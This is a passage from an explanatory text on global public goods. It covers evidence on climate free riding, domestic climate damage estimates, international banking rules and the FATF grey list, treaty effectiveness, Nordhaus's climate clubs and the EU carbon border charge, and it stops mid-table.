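This record fits the theory of free riding, but it may have another cause. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger looked for evidence of free riding in policy data, archives and interviews, and found little. They argued that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty is in force. In their view, the main obstacle is conflict within each country over who pays. Coal miners and oil companies stand to lose from climate policy, while makers of wind turbines stand to gain, and policy depends on which side has more political power.

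Plenty of evidence supports this view. Finland and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the European Union still started its carbon market in 2005. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later, after a change of government. The United States' departures from the Paris Agreement and its return also followed elections, and other countries' policies had not changed enough to explain them.

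Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that this was the wrong test. Aklin and Mildenberger had assumed that if free riding were the problem, governments would respond in kind to each other's policies and would do nothing without a treaty. Standard models of collective action imply neither. In the ten-country example, supplying a unit leaves a country worse off whatever the others do, so it has no reason to react when another country drops out. And the large member of a privileged group acts without a treaty. The policies that Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed therefore cannot show whether free riding matters.

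Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their conclusion. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but if free-riding theory predicts neither retaliation nor inaction, then weak climate policy is not evidence for it either, since a powerful coal lobby would produce the same result.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* measures how much the rest of the world has pledged to cut for each tonne that the United States has pledged. It finds that all the pledges together would lower global emissions in 2030 by 12 to 24 per cent, compared with what forecasters had expected without them. Large foreign pledges would show that the United States was not acting alone, but not that American pledges caused the others or that governments would keep their pledges.

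Sweden is a better test of free riding because it is small. It produces about 0.1 per cent of the world's emissions, so it gets almost no climate benefit from its own cuts, and a government concerned only with that benefit would not tax carbon. Sweden's carbon tax is among the highest in the world. For many years, though, Sweden taxed manufacturers at a much lower rate than households, largely because the manufacturers competed with foreign firms that paid no such tax.

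The two explanations overlap. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. Senators from coal states had their own reasons to oppose a treaty, and the complaint that other countries would do nothing helped them win over the rest of the Senate. Free riding also weakens support for cuts at home. When most of the benefit of a cut goes to foreigners, fewer voters have a reason to fight for it, while the miners who lose their jobs all live in the country.

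### Damage at home

The largest economies may benefit enough from their own emissions cuts to justify the cost, although the argument above assumes that no country does. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimate that warming does roughly ten times as much economic damage as earlier studies found.

Earlier studies mostly compared countries' output in years when their own weather was unusually hot or cool, and concluded that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by 1 to 3 per cent. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, revised January 2026), Bilal and Känzig instead used the global average temperature, which fluctuates naturally because of volcanic eruptions, solar cycles and El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. They isolated the part of each fluctuation that earlier temperatures did not predict, then tracked output per person over the next ten years.

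In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, world output per person fell by up to 14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 22 per cent) after an unexpected 1°C rise in global temperature. In data for 43 countries going back to 1860, it fell by up to 18 per cent. These rises partly faded within a few years, and Bilal and Känzig calculate that a permanent 1°C rise would lower output by more than 20 per cent. They attribute about half the effect to heatwaves, droughts, storms and heavy rain, which follow global temperature more closely than the temperature of any one country.

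A government that decides alone should keep cutting emissions until avoiding the next tonne costs as much as the damage it would do at home. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) compared that domestic damage with the cost of measures such as wind power, electric cars and insulation.

| | Using local temperature, as earlier studies did | Using global temperature |
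|---|---|---|
| Damage to the United States per tonne of carbon dioxide | $22 | $226 |
| Damage to the European Union per tonne | $28 | $216 |
| Share of the US economy worth decarbonising alone | 30% | 86% |
| Share of the EU economy worth decarbonising alone | 32% | 84% |

About 23 per cent would be worth decarbonising even if warming did no damage, because clean electricity and transport are already cheaper for many uses. That is a large change since Kyoto, when there were few affordable substitutes.

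The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the main study in 2026, but its estimates are still uncertain. A strong El Niño warms the planet by only a fraction of a degree, so the figures for 1°C are extrapolations. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that they have to assume larger, permanent and expected warming has similar effects. They also conclude that world output per person would now be more than 20 per cent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that this large loss went unnoticed because it built up in small steps, hidden by the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

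A single worldwide series also contains few independent events, and an oil crisis or a war in a warm year could distort the results. Bilal and Känzig's results held up when they controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, left out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and analysed shorter periods separately. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, accepts that earlier methods may miss damage that strikes many countries at once. Its main criticism is that a single global figure hides the differences between places. Those differences matter because a country's case for acting alone depends on the damage it would suffer itself.

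The estimates for individual economies are less certain than those for the world, and Bilal and Känzig advise caution about them. For the European Union, they also had to use an American estimate of the cost of cutting emissions. But they cite an average cost of about $80 for each tonne that decarbonisation policies avoid, so the damage to the United States could be less than half their estimate of $226 a tonne and typical policies would still pay for themselves.

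### What a treaty could still add

If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States is harming itself, not free riding, when it lets its emissions rise. It would be doing so either because its leaders do not believe the damage is so large or because the industries that would pay for cuts have more influence than the people who would benefit. A treaty that only stopped other countries from free riding would solve neither problem.

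Smaller countries would still have too little reason to act. The domestic damage per tonne is proportional to the size of the economy, so a country with a tenth of America's output would lose about $23. If its costs were similar, it would benefit from decarbonising only about 30 per cent of its economy, much like the United States under the older estimates. Bilal and Känzig calculate that the damage to the whole world is $1,367 per tonne, enough to justify even removing carbon dioxide from the air, which costs more than $240 per tonne.

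Leakage also weakens the case for acting alone. Bilal and Känzig treat other countries' emissions as fixed. If other countries emitted an extra tenth of a tonne for every tonne the United States cut, the benefit to the United States would be a tenth smaller. A treaty could prevent this by limiting emissions everywhere, and a charge on the carbon in imports could prevent some of it.

The United States and the European Union produce about a sixth of the world's emissions. If both decarbonised as far as Bilal and Känzig recommend, global emissions would fall by roughly 13 per cent. Most of the remaining cuts would have to come from elsewhere, and the United States gains as much from a tonne cut in Indonesia as from one cut in Ohio. By these figures, it should be willing to pay up to $226 to have that tonne cut if nobody else would. But the European Union would gain $216 from the same cut, so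 each would prefer the other to pay.

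## Financial stability: common rules without a treaty

Banking regulators have reached more agreement than climate negotiators, with much less law. No treaty sets how much capital a bank must hold, yet most large economies apply rules written by a committee that meets in Basel, Switzerland. The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, also work without treaties. Some proposals for governing AI are modeled on these bodies.

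### How a bank failure crosses borders

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose. A bank that has lent out 100 and has capital of 8 can lose 8 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Losses beyond that fall on those depositors and lenders, many of whom may be abroad.

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the working day. Other banks had already paid it in German marks, but it was still morning in New York, and they never received the dollars they were due in return.

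The failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread less directly. A money market fund, which invested savers' cash in short-term loans, had lent to Lehman and could no longer repay its savers in full. Worried savers withdrew money from similar funds, which were among the main lenders of dollars to European banks. Those banks then cut lending and sold assets. Prices fell, and banks that had never dealt with Lehman made losses too.

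A government may gain from lax financial rules if foreigners bear enough of the losses. Suppose lax rules bring a country an extra 3 a year in profits, jobs and taxes, but add an average of 10 a year to the cost of financial crises. If foreigners bear 8 of that 10, the country bears 2 and gains 1 overall, while the rest of the world loses 8. If foreigners bear only 4, the country bears 6 and loses 3 overall.

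Some of Iceland's losses fell on other countries in this way. Its regulators let three banks grow until their assets were nearly ten times the country's annual output. One of them, Landsbanki, took deposits online from savers in Britain and the Netherlands. When it collapsed in October 2008, more than 300,000 of these savers lost access to their money, and their own governments reimbursed them. Icelandic voters twice refused to guarantee repayment to those governments. The sale of the bank's assets eventually covered the claims, but this was uncertain in 2008.

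### Evidence that banks move risk abroad

A country that tightens its rules alone may push some risk elsewhere, much as emissions cuts in one country can raise emissions in another. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, looked for this effect in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking industry. Their data covered 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 1,976 localities across 16 countries.

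The study compared firms in the same country whose local banks have parents in different countries. In the Czech Republic, for example, one town's main bank might belong to an Austrian group and another's to a Belgian one. Both towns are under Czech law, so a difference in lending may reflect the rules in Austria and Belgium. The study used lending to firms without audited accounts as its measure of risk. These firms made up about half the sample.

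Banks lent more readily to such firms when the banks' home country tightly restricted activities like insurance, property and securities trading. An earlier version, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), compares banks from a country at the 75th percentile of strictness with banks from one at the 25th. With the stricter home rules, an unaudited firm was 6.9 per cent less likely to be turned down or discouraged from applying. There was no significant difference for audited firms. Strict capital rules had a similar effect only where home supervision was weak.

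Ongena and colleagues could not see which bank had dealt with which firm, so they assumed that firms used the banks in their own town. A firm without an auditor may also be sound but too small to pay for one. The study shows that strict rules at home can change lending abroad, but not that the extra loans went bad.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested more directly whether money goes where rules are lax. They tracked bank lending and investment from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Other things being equal, foreign banks' claims on the country with the fewest banking restrictions grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most, a large gap given average growth of 2.9 per cent. Banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in laxer ones.

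The effect was much stronger if the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. A poor country with weak courts therefore gains little by loosening its rules. The temptation to loosen them is greatest for established financial centres, where a failure also does the most damage abroad. But banks may have moved some of the money to escape rules that were costly and useless, so not all of these flows necessarily made the world's banks riskier.

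### Capital rules by agreement

The central bank governors of a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, a few months after Herstatt failed. Its first agreement on capital, in 1988, required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A loan of 100 to a company counted in full, so the bank needed 8 of capital. A mortgage of 100 counted as 50, so the bank needed only 4.

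The agreement began with a worry about competition. In the early 1980s, after several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese rivals with less capital would undercut them. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Other governments soon decided they would rather help write the rules than have them imposed on their banks.

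After the 2008 crisis the Committee agreed on stricter rules, known as Basel III. The G20 governments also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Each year it lists the roughly thirty banks whose failure would most endanger the world's financial system, and these banks have to hold extra capital.

| Step | Who takes it | What binds a state |
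|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | The Basel Committee, by consensus | Nothing: its decisions have no legal force |
| Turn it into law | Each country's parliament or regulators | A political commitment by members |
| Inspect the banks | National supervisors | National law |
| Compare national rules with the standard | Assessors from other members of the Basel Committee | A published grade |
| Examine the whole financial system | The International Monetary Fund (IMF), every five or ten years for the most important financial centres | Membership of the IMF obliges them to accept the review, but not its advice |
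| Check whether members carry out agreed reforms | The FSB, through peer reviews | A published report |

In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. In 2025 the Committee gave Britain's rules on stable funding and on large loans to single borrowers the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

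States mostly comply because their banks want to do business abroad. A regulator in New York can refuse a licence to a bank from a country with poor supervision, and investors may charge such a bank more for loans. These pressures are weak for a country whose banks operate only at home.

### How far states apply the latest rules

The Basel Committee completed most of Basel III in 2017 and the market-risk rules, which cover losses from trading, in 2019. Members were supposed to apply both from January 2023. According to the Committee, by the end of September 2025 the rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 80 per cent of 27 member jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40 per cent.

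Only about a third of jurisdictions had put every revised standard fully into effect, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, and Turkey and India had not fully applied any. In March 2026 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee said that about 75 per cent of jurisdictions had applied the standards or soon would (MLex, *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation*, 2026).

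The United States has been among the slowest to adopt the Basel standard. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that went beyond the standard, but dropped them after opposition from banks, Congress and some governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They published a new version on 19 March 2026 and were expected to complete it later in the year, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) estimates that the new version and related proposals would lower required capital by up to 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for small community banks.

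In 2025 the European Union postponed its market-risk rules to January 2027, and Britain postponed its whole package until then, both citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. Aklin and Mildenberger found little sign that governments match each other's climate policies, but on bank rules these governments openly said they were doing so. A bank can move its trading from London to New York far more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace, so a financial regulator who goes first has more to lose than a climate regulator who does.

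### Dollars in an emergency

Capital rules are meant to make crises rarer. Once a crisis begins, banks around the world need dollars, which only the Federal Reserve can create without limit, because they borrow and lend in dollars even in countries that use other currencies.

In a crisis, the Federal Reserve supplies dollars to other central banks through swap lines. The European Central Bank, for example, hands over euros and receives dollars at the day's exchange rate. It lends the dollars to European banks, and later returns them to the Federal Reserve at the same rate, with interest. If a European bank fails in the meantime, the European Central Bank bears the loss.

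The Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines to 14 central banks during the 2007–09 crisis, and had more than $580 billion outstanding at the peak in December 2008. Lending through the lines peaked at about $450 billion in spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve earned interest on these loans and lost nothing.

This is close to a best-shot good in a privileged group. Without dollars, European banks would have dumped American securities and stopped lending to American companies, so the United States had enough reason to act alone. Kindleberger thought the leading power should lend this way in a panic.

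The supplier also decides who gets the dollars. In 2008 the Federal Reserve granted swap lines to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, but turned down Iceland. Since 2013 it has kept permanent lines with only five central banks, those of Britain, Canada, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland. Other countries benefit from calmer markets, which are a public good, but direct access to the lines is a club good. The US Treasury can be more openly political. In October 2025 it gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line shortly before an election, and President Trump said American generosity depended on the result.

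### Money laundering and the grey list

Criminals who want to hide money look for the country with the weakest controls, which makes the fight against money laundering close to a weakest-link problem. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. It writes standards on matters such as checking customers' identities, reporting suspicious payments and recording who really owns a company. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards, most of them through regional bodies.

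Officials from other countries assess each country in turn. They read its laws, visit for a few weeks and rate both the rules and their results. The members then discuss and adopt the assessment report. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to correct them. The "black list" is for the most serious cases. The FATF asks its members to take extra precautions against these countries or, at worst, to restrict financial dealings with them.

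The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024. The country strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns companies and prosecuted more money launderers, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). In June 2026 the FATF judged that the country had substantially completed its action plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were real, and the country left the list on 30 October.

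Three other countries left the grey list on the same day, leaving 18 countries and territories on it, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and the FATF does not tell banks to make extra checks on every customer from a listed country. Banks often become more cautious anyway. A bank in a small country usually relies on a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, to make payments in dollars or euros. The correspondent earns little from the account but can be fined heavily if criminals use it. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. When a listing makes an account look riskier, the correspondent may charge more, delay payments or close the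 account.

Two IMF economists, Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated the cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, using quarterly data for 2000–2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Listed countries tend to have other problems that also deter investors. To separate these from the effect of the list, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical method, to select the most relevant controls from 2,842 candidates, including interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings.

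Capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of a listing (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for roughly a third of the fall. The percentages are of quarterly GDP, so 7.6 per cent is about 1.9 per cent of annual GDP for each quarter affected. When Kida and Paetzold counted only the quarters next to the announcement, the estimate was 4.8 per cent. Fewer than 1 in 100 of their observations came from around a listing, so a few unusual cases could have influenced the result.

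In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller fall in inflows, equal to 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the published listing from adjustments that banks had already made while the FATF was assessing the country. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because correspondent banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

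Governments respond to the threat. Business groups have used the fear of economic damage to press them to comply, according to La Trobe University (2024). Lagarda and Verastegui did not try to measure whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

The penalty is hardest on the countries least able to avoid it. Assessors have rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country with few trained investigators needs money and staff, the usual remedy for a weakest-link good, but a listing reduces the money coming in. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to give such countries more support without lowering its standards.

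Rich countries face less pressure. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF adopted a new assessment of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. Even if the assessment is harsh, few foreign banks could realistically stop dealing in dollars.

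### Harming oneself and harming neighbours

Some economists doubt that financial regulation needs so many international rules and institutions. Rodrik, in *Putting Global Governance in its Place*, accepts two standard grounds for global rules: a global commons, such as the climate, and "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, through which a country gains at others' expense. Rodrik classes poor financial regulation as a "beggar-thyself" policy, whose costs fall mainly on the country that adopts it. In the example of lax rules, the policy is beggar-thy-neighbour if foreigners bear 8 of the 10 in costs, and beggar-thyself if they bear only 4.

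Rodrik blames beggar-thyself policies on failures of national government, which international agreements cannot correct. In an article on the Global Policy Forum website, he argues that governments waste effort making such policies uniform. Global rules could instead require each country to decide openly, consult widely and use evidence, while leaving the result to its voters.

Much of what happened in 2008 supports this view. The United States lost nearly 9 million jobs after its regulators allowed reckless mortgage lending. Ireland spent about €64 billion rescuing its banks, more than a third of its annual output. Both countries would have gained from stricter rules whatever other countries did. In Canada, where regulators had been more careful, no bank failed or needed the government to buy its shares.

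But careful regulation did not protect Canada's economy, which shrank by about 3 per cent in 2009, slightly more than the American economy. It shrank largely because Americans bought fewer Canadian goods. The German and Japanese economies shrank by more than 5 per cent. German regulators were partly to blame, since several German banks had bought American mortgage securities. Japanese banks had bought relatively few, and Japan suffered mainly because its exports collapsed.

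The American failure was therefore a beggar-thyself policy that also did great harm abroad. Rodrik is right that free riding does not explain it, because the United States already had enough reason to regulate better. But even a government that served its own country perfectly would regulate less than is best for the world. Suppose a further rise in capital requirements costs the country 1 and prevents average losses of 0.9 at home and 0.6 abroad. Considering only its own interests, the country is right to refuse, because it would lose 0.1, although the world as a whole would gain 0.5.

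Common rules can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts them. The version of the Basel rules in force before the crisis let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In the summer of 2007, British regulators approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank then needed less capital, so it announced a higher dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings.

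The case for a common minimum is strongest for large banks that operate across borders, for which the Committee originally wrote its rules. Lowering capital requirements for American community banks is therefore mostly a domestic matter, while lowering them for the largest American banks affects every country where those banks borrow and lend.

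## Penalties and payments that get states to contribute

The Basel rules spread without a treaty partly because banks from badly supervised countries can lose business abroad. Most global public goods lack such pressure, so governments that want others to contribute have to penalize holdouts or pay for contributions. They usually write the terms into a treaty.

### Do treaties work?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) pooled the evidence on treaties' effects across all fields for the first time. They found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved, 82 of which reported results in enough detail to combine. The review covers 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

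Research by Mathieu Poirier and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. In those five fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement clause threatening a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses. They may not need such clauses, because a country can close its own market to a partner that breaks its promises.

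These treaties may have had effects that studies failed to detect. Nearly every state has joined the main United Nations treaties, so researchers have few non-members to compare with the members.

A treaty's effect is also hard to separate from governments' reasons for joining it. If governments sign only treaties that require what they already meant to do, members will behave better than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed how serious this selection problem is. They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added to each a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, GATT.

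Membership was significant in about a third of the models, though chance alone should have produced a significant result in only nine or ten of them. Membership seemed to reduce torture and lengthen lives. Tests of a treaty on trade in endangered species produced similarly high rates of false results, and that treaty appeared to cut infant mortality by 8 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem, and some created new false results.

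Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that GATT was associated with a large fall in child labour, one of the review's more surprising findings. Trade may have made families rich enough to keep their children out of work. But GATT membership also appeared to reduce torture in a test where researchers expected no effect, which casts doubt on the child labour finding.

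A treaty can also look harmful because of which states choose to sign it. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit.

A treaty can still constrain governments that chose to join it. Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons had estimated that this promise made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Jana von Stein, another political scientist, used a model that accounted for which governments chose to make the promise, and got 13 points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the gap came from other differences between the models. When they compared countries that had made the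 promise with similar countries that had not, the effect was close to Simmons's original figure. But this method can only match countries on characteristics that researchers have measured.

Pooling studies cannot remove a bias they share. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a comparison of results by study design. This comparison can show whether studies with weaker designs report larger effects, but not whether those with stronger designs are free of bias.

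Selection usually makes treaties look better than they are, so it cannot easily explain why five fields show no effect, but it does weaken the favourable results. Governments that accept penalties probably expect to comply, so treaties with enforcement might do better even if nobody ever imposed a sanction. The review also found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that effects were much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty was in force. The researchers attribute this pattern to the persuasion and publicity that surround negotiations, but governments that changed their policies first and then signed would produce the same pattern.

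### A climate club

Theory supports enforcement, as do the pooled studies. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how large a penalty would have to be to overcome free riding on climate change. Club members would set a carbon price at or above an agreed target, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains by doing so. Suppose the target price is $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, all other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The table shows the country's net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

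| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would pay $11.9 billion to cut emissions as a member and avoid $10.7 billion in climate damage. If it stayed out, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion in damage, mostly because of other countries' cuts. With the tariff, staying out would cost it a further $15.6 billion. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion by charging the tariff on countries still outside, because a large importer's tariff forces foreign sellers to lower their prices. Even without that gain, the United States would be $7.4 billion better off as a member.

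Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff, and a club that began with Kyoto's original members and no tariff dissolved.

| Target carbon price | Emissions cut if every region joins | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions at tariffs of 2 per cent or more |
| $25 | 18% | Nine regions at 1 per cent; all 15 at 2 per cent or more |
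| $50 | 36% | About three at 2 per cent, in an unstable club; 13 at 6 per cent |
| $100 | 72% | About four at 9 per cent, in an unstable club; not all even at 10 per cent |

Higher carbon prices make the club less attractive because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply, while the penalty for staying out doesn't change. In one case, a country that would choose a price of $2.50 on its own has to raise it to $25. If damages are four times higher, the increase is from $10 to $100. At medium tariffs, so few countries join the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide is lower than with a $50 target.

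If Bilal and Känzig's damage estimates are right, the largest economies should want carbon prices well above $100 even without a climate club. A country with a tenth of America's output would choose a price of about $23 on its own, so it would need little pressure to join a club that required $25, but a very large penalty to accept $200.

The model also excludes retaliation by outsiders. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Countries that expected to stay out would have little reason to agree to these changes. Nordhaus warned of the danger to the world trading system.

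### Europe's carbon border charge

The closest existing policy to a climate club is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which came into full force on 1 January 2026. It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, and will start handing them over in 2027. The price follows the EU's carbon market, at about €70–80 a tonne, according to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026). Importers pay less if European producers get some of their permits free or if the exporter has paid a carbon price at home.

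Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne. The importer's charge is €150 per tonne of steel, before any allowance for free permits. If the exporting country has a carbon price of €10 per tonne, the importer deducts €20. A government that prices carbon can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the charge is mainly meant to stop factories from moving to countries with weaker rules, and it applies only to the carbon in certain exports. Nordhaus rejected such charges as a way to attract members. Power stations, for example, produce a large part of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on traded electricity would hardly affect them.

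India is among the countries with the most at stake. It sells about $76 billion of goods a year to the EU, and the charge applies to about a tenth of them, nearly all iron and steel. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, estimates that the charge will amount to a tax of 20–35 per cent on some products. If that rate applied to all the affected exports, the cost would equal a uniform tariff of 2 to 3.5 per cent on everything India sells to the EU. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff of that size was enough to get countries to join the club at the lower carbon prices, but every member imposed it. The affected exports are worth only 0.2 per cent of India's output. Indian steelmakers could also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would reduce the charge without reducing emissions.

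India has introduced a carbon price but opposes Europe's carbon charge. The carbon market it launched in 2026 covers about 477 million tonnes of emissions a year, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* (2026), or roughly a tenth of the country's total. Its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, promised to keep opposing the European charge at the COP31 climate summit, according to 24tv.ua's *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу* (2026). Britain wants to link its carbon market to Europe's so that each side exempts the other.

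Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have also introduced new carbon prices, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026). The timing is consistent with European pressure, but carbon pricing was already spreading, and governments can adopt it for other reasons, such as raising revenue. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and markets, which cover just over 29 per cent of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. An exporter paying that average would still owe most of the European charge.

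Other trading partners have challenged the charge. On 25 September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear a Russian complaint (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which still cannot hear cases. In October the United States opened a trade investigation into the charge, often the first step towards retaliation (The Indian Express, 2026, *US begins probe into EU's carbon border tax*). The EU had already promised in August 2025 to apply the charge more flexibly, to meet American concerns about small businesses. A clause in India's trade deal with the EU could entitle Indian exporters to the same concessions, so an exception for one powerful country may weaken the charge for others too.

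### Paying countries to contribute

A tariff cannot make a country build disease laboratories it cannot afford. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from the club for a similar reason. When a country lacks the money, or when most of the benefit goes abroad, other governments can pay part of the cost.

States can encourage each other to contribute by matching contributions. In the ten-country example, a unit costs its supplier 2.5 and benefits every country by 1. Suppose each country promises to pay 0.17 towards every unit that another supplies. The supplier then receives 1.53 from the other nine and pays 0.97 itself, which is less than its benefit, so it supplies the unit. When all ten do this, each gains 7.5, the same as under full cooperation.

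No country gains by withdrawing its matching promise, because each of the others would then have to pay 1.14 for a benefit of 1 and would stop contributing. A more generous match of 0.2 is less stable, because one country could withdraw its promise and the others would still contribute. The match has to be only just large enough to make contributing worthwhile, so governments must know one another's costs and benefits quite precisely.

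Existing funds use looser forms of matching. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, has given $1.4 billion in grants that it says attracted more than $10 billion from other sources. Governments and development banks might have spent part of that $10 billion anyway, so the figure may overstate what the grants achieved.

Compensation covers a country's extra cost of doing something that mainly helps others, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for poorer members. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that promises of assistance substantially increased participation in environmental treaties. But joining a treaty is easier than carrying it out, and the countries that stand to gain most from assistance may be the least able to comply.

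Negotiations over compensation can also fail to produce a stable agreement. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and need a majority to agree on how to divide it. If they start with 100 each, two of them can vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the cycle can repeat without end. Nordhaus therefore left payments between members out of the club.

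Development banks, such as the World Bank, can borrow cheaply because governments back them, and they lend that money to countries. A loan spreads a country's costs over time, but the country still has to repay it. In the ten-country example, the borrower would gain from supplying a unit only if it received a grant of more than 1.5, or a loan cheap enough to be worth as much. Ordinary loans therefore suit projects that pay for themselves at home, such as a profitable solar plant, much better than they suit disease surveillance in a poor country.

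Club de Madrid's brief on financing gives the sums that some of the main funds have raised.

| Fund | What it does | Money |
|---|---|---|
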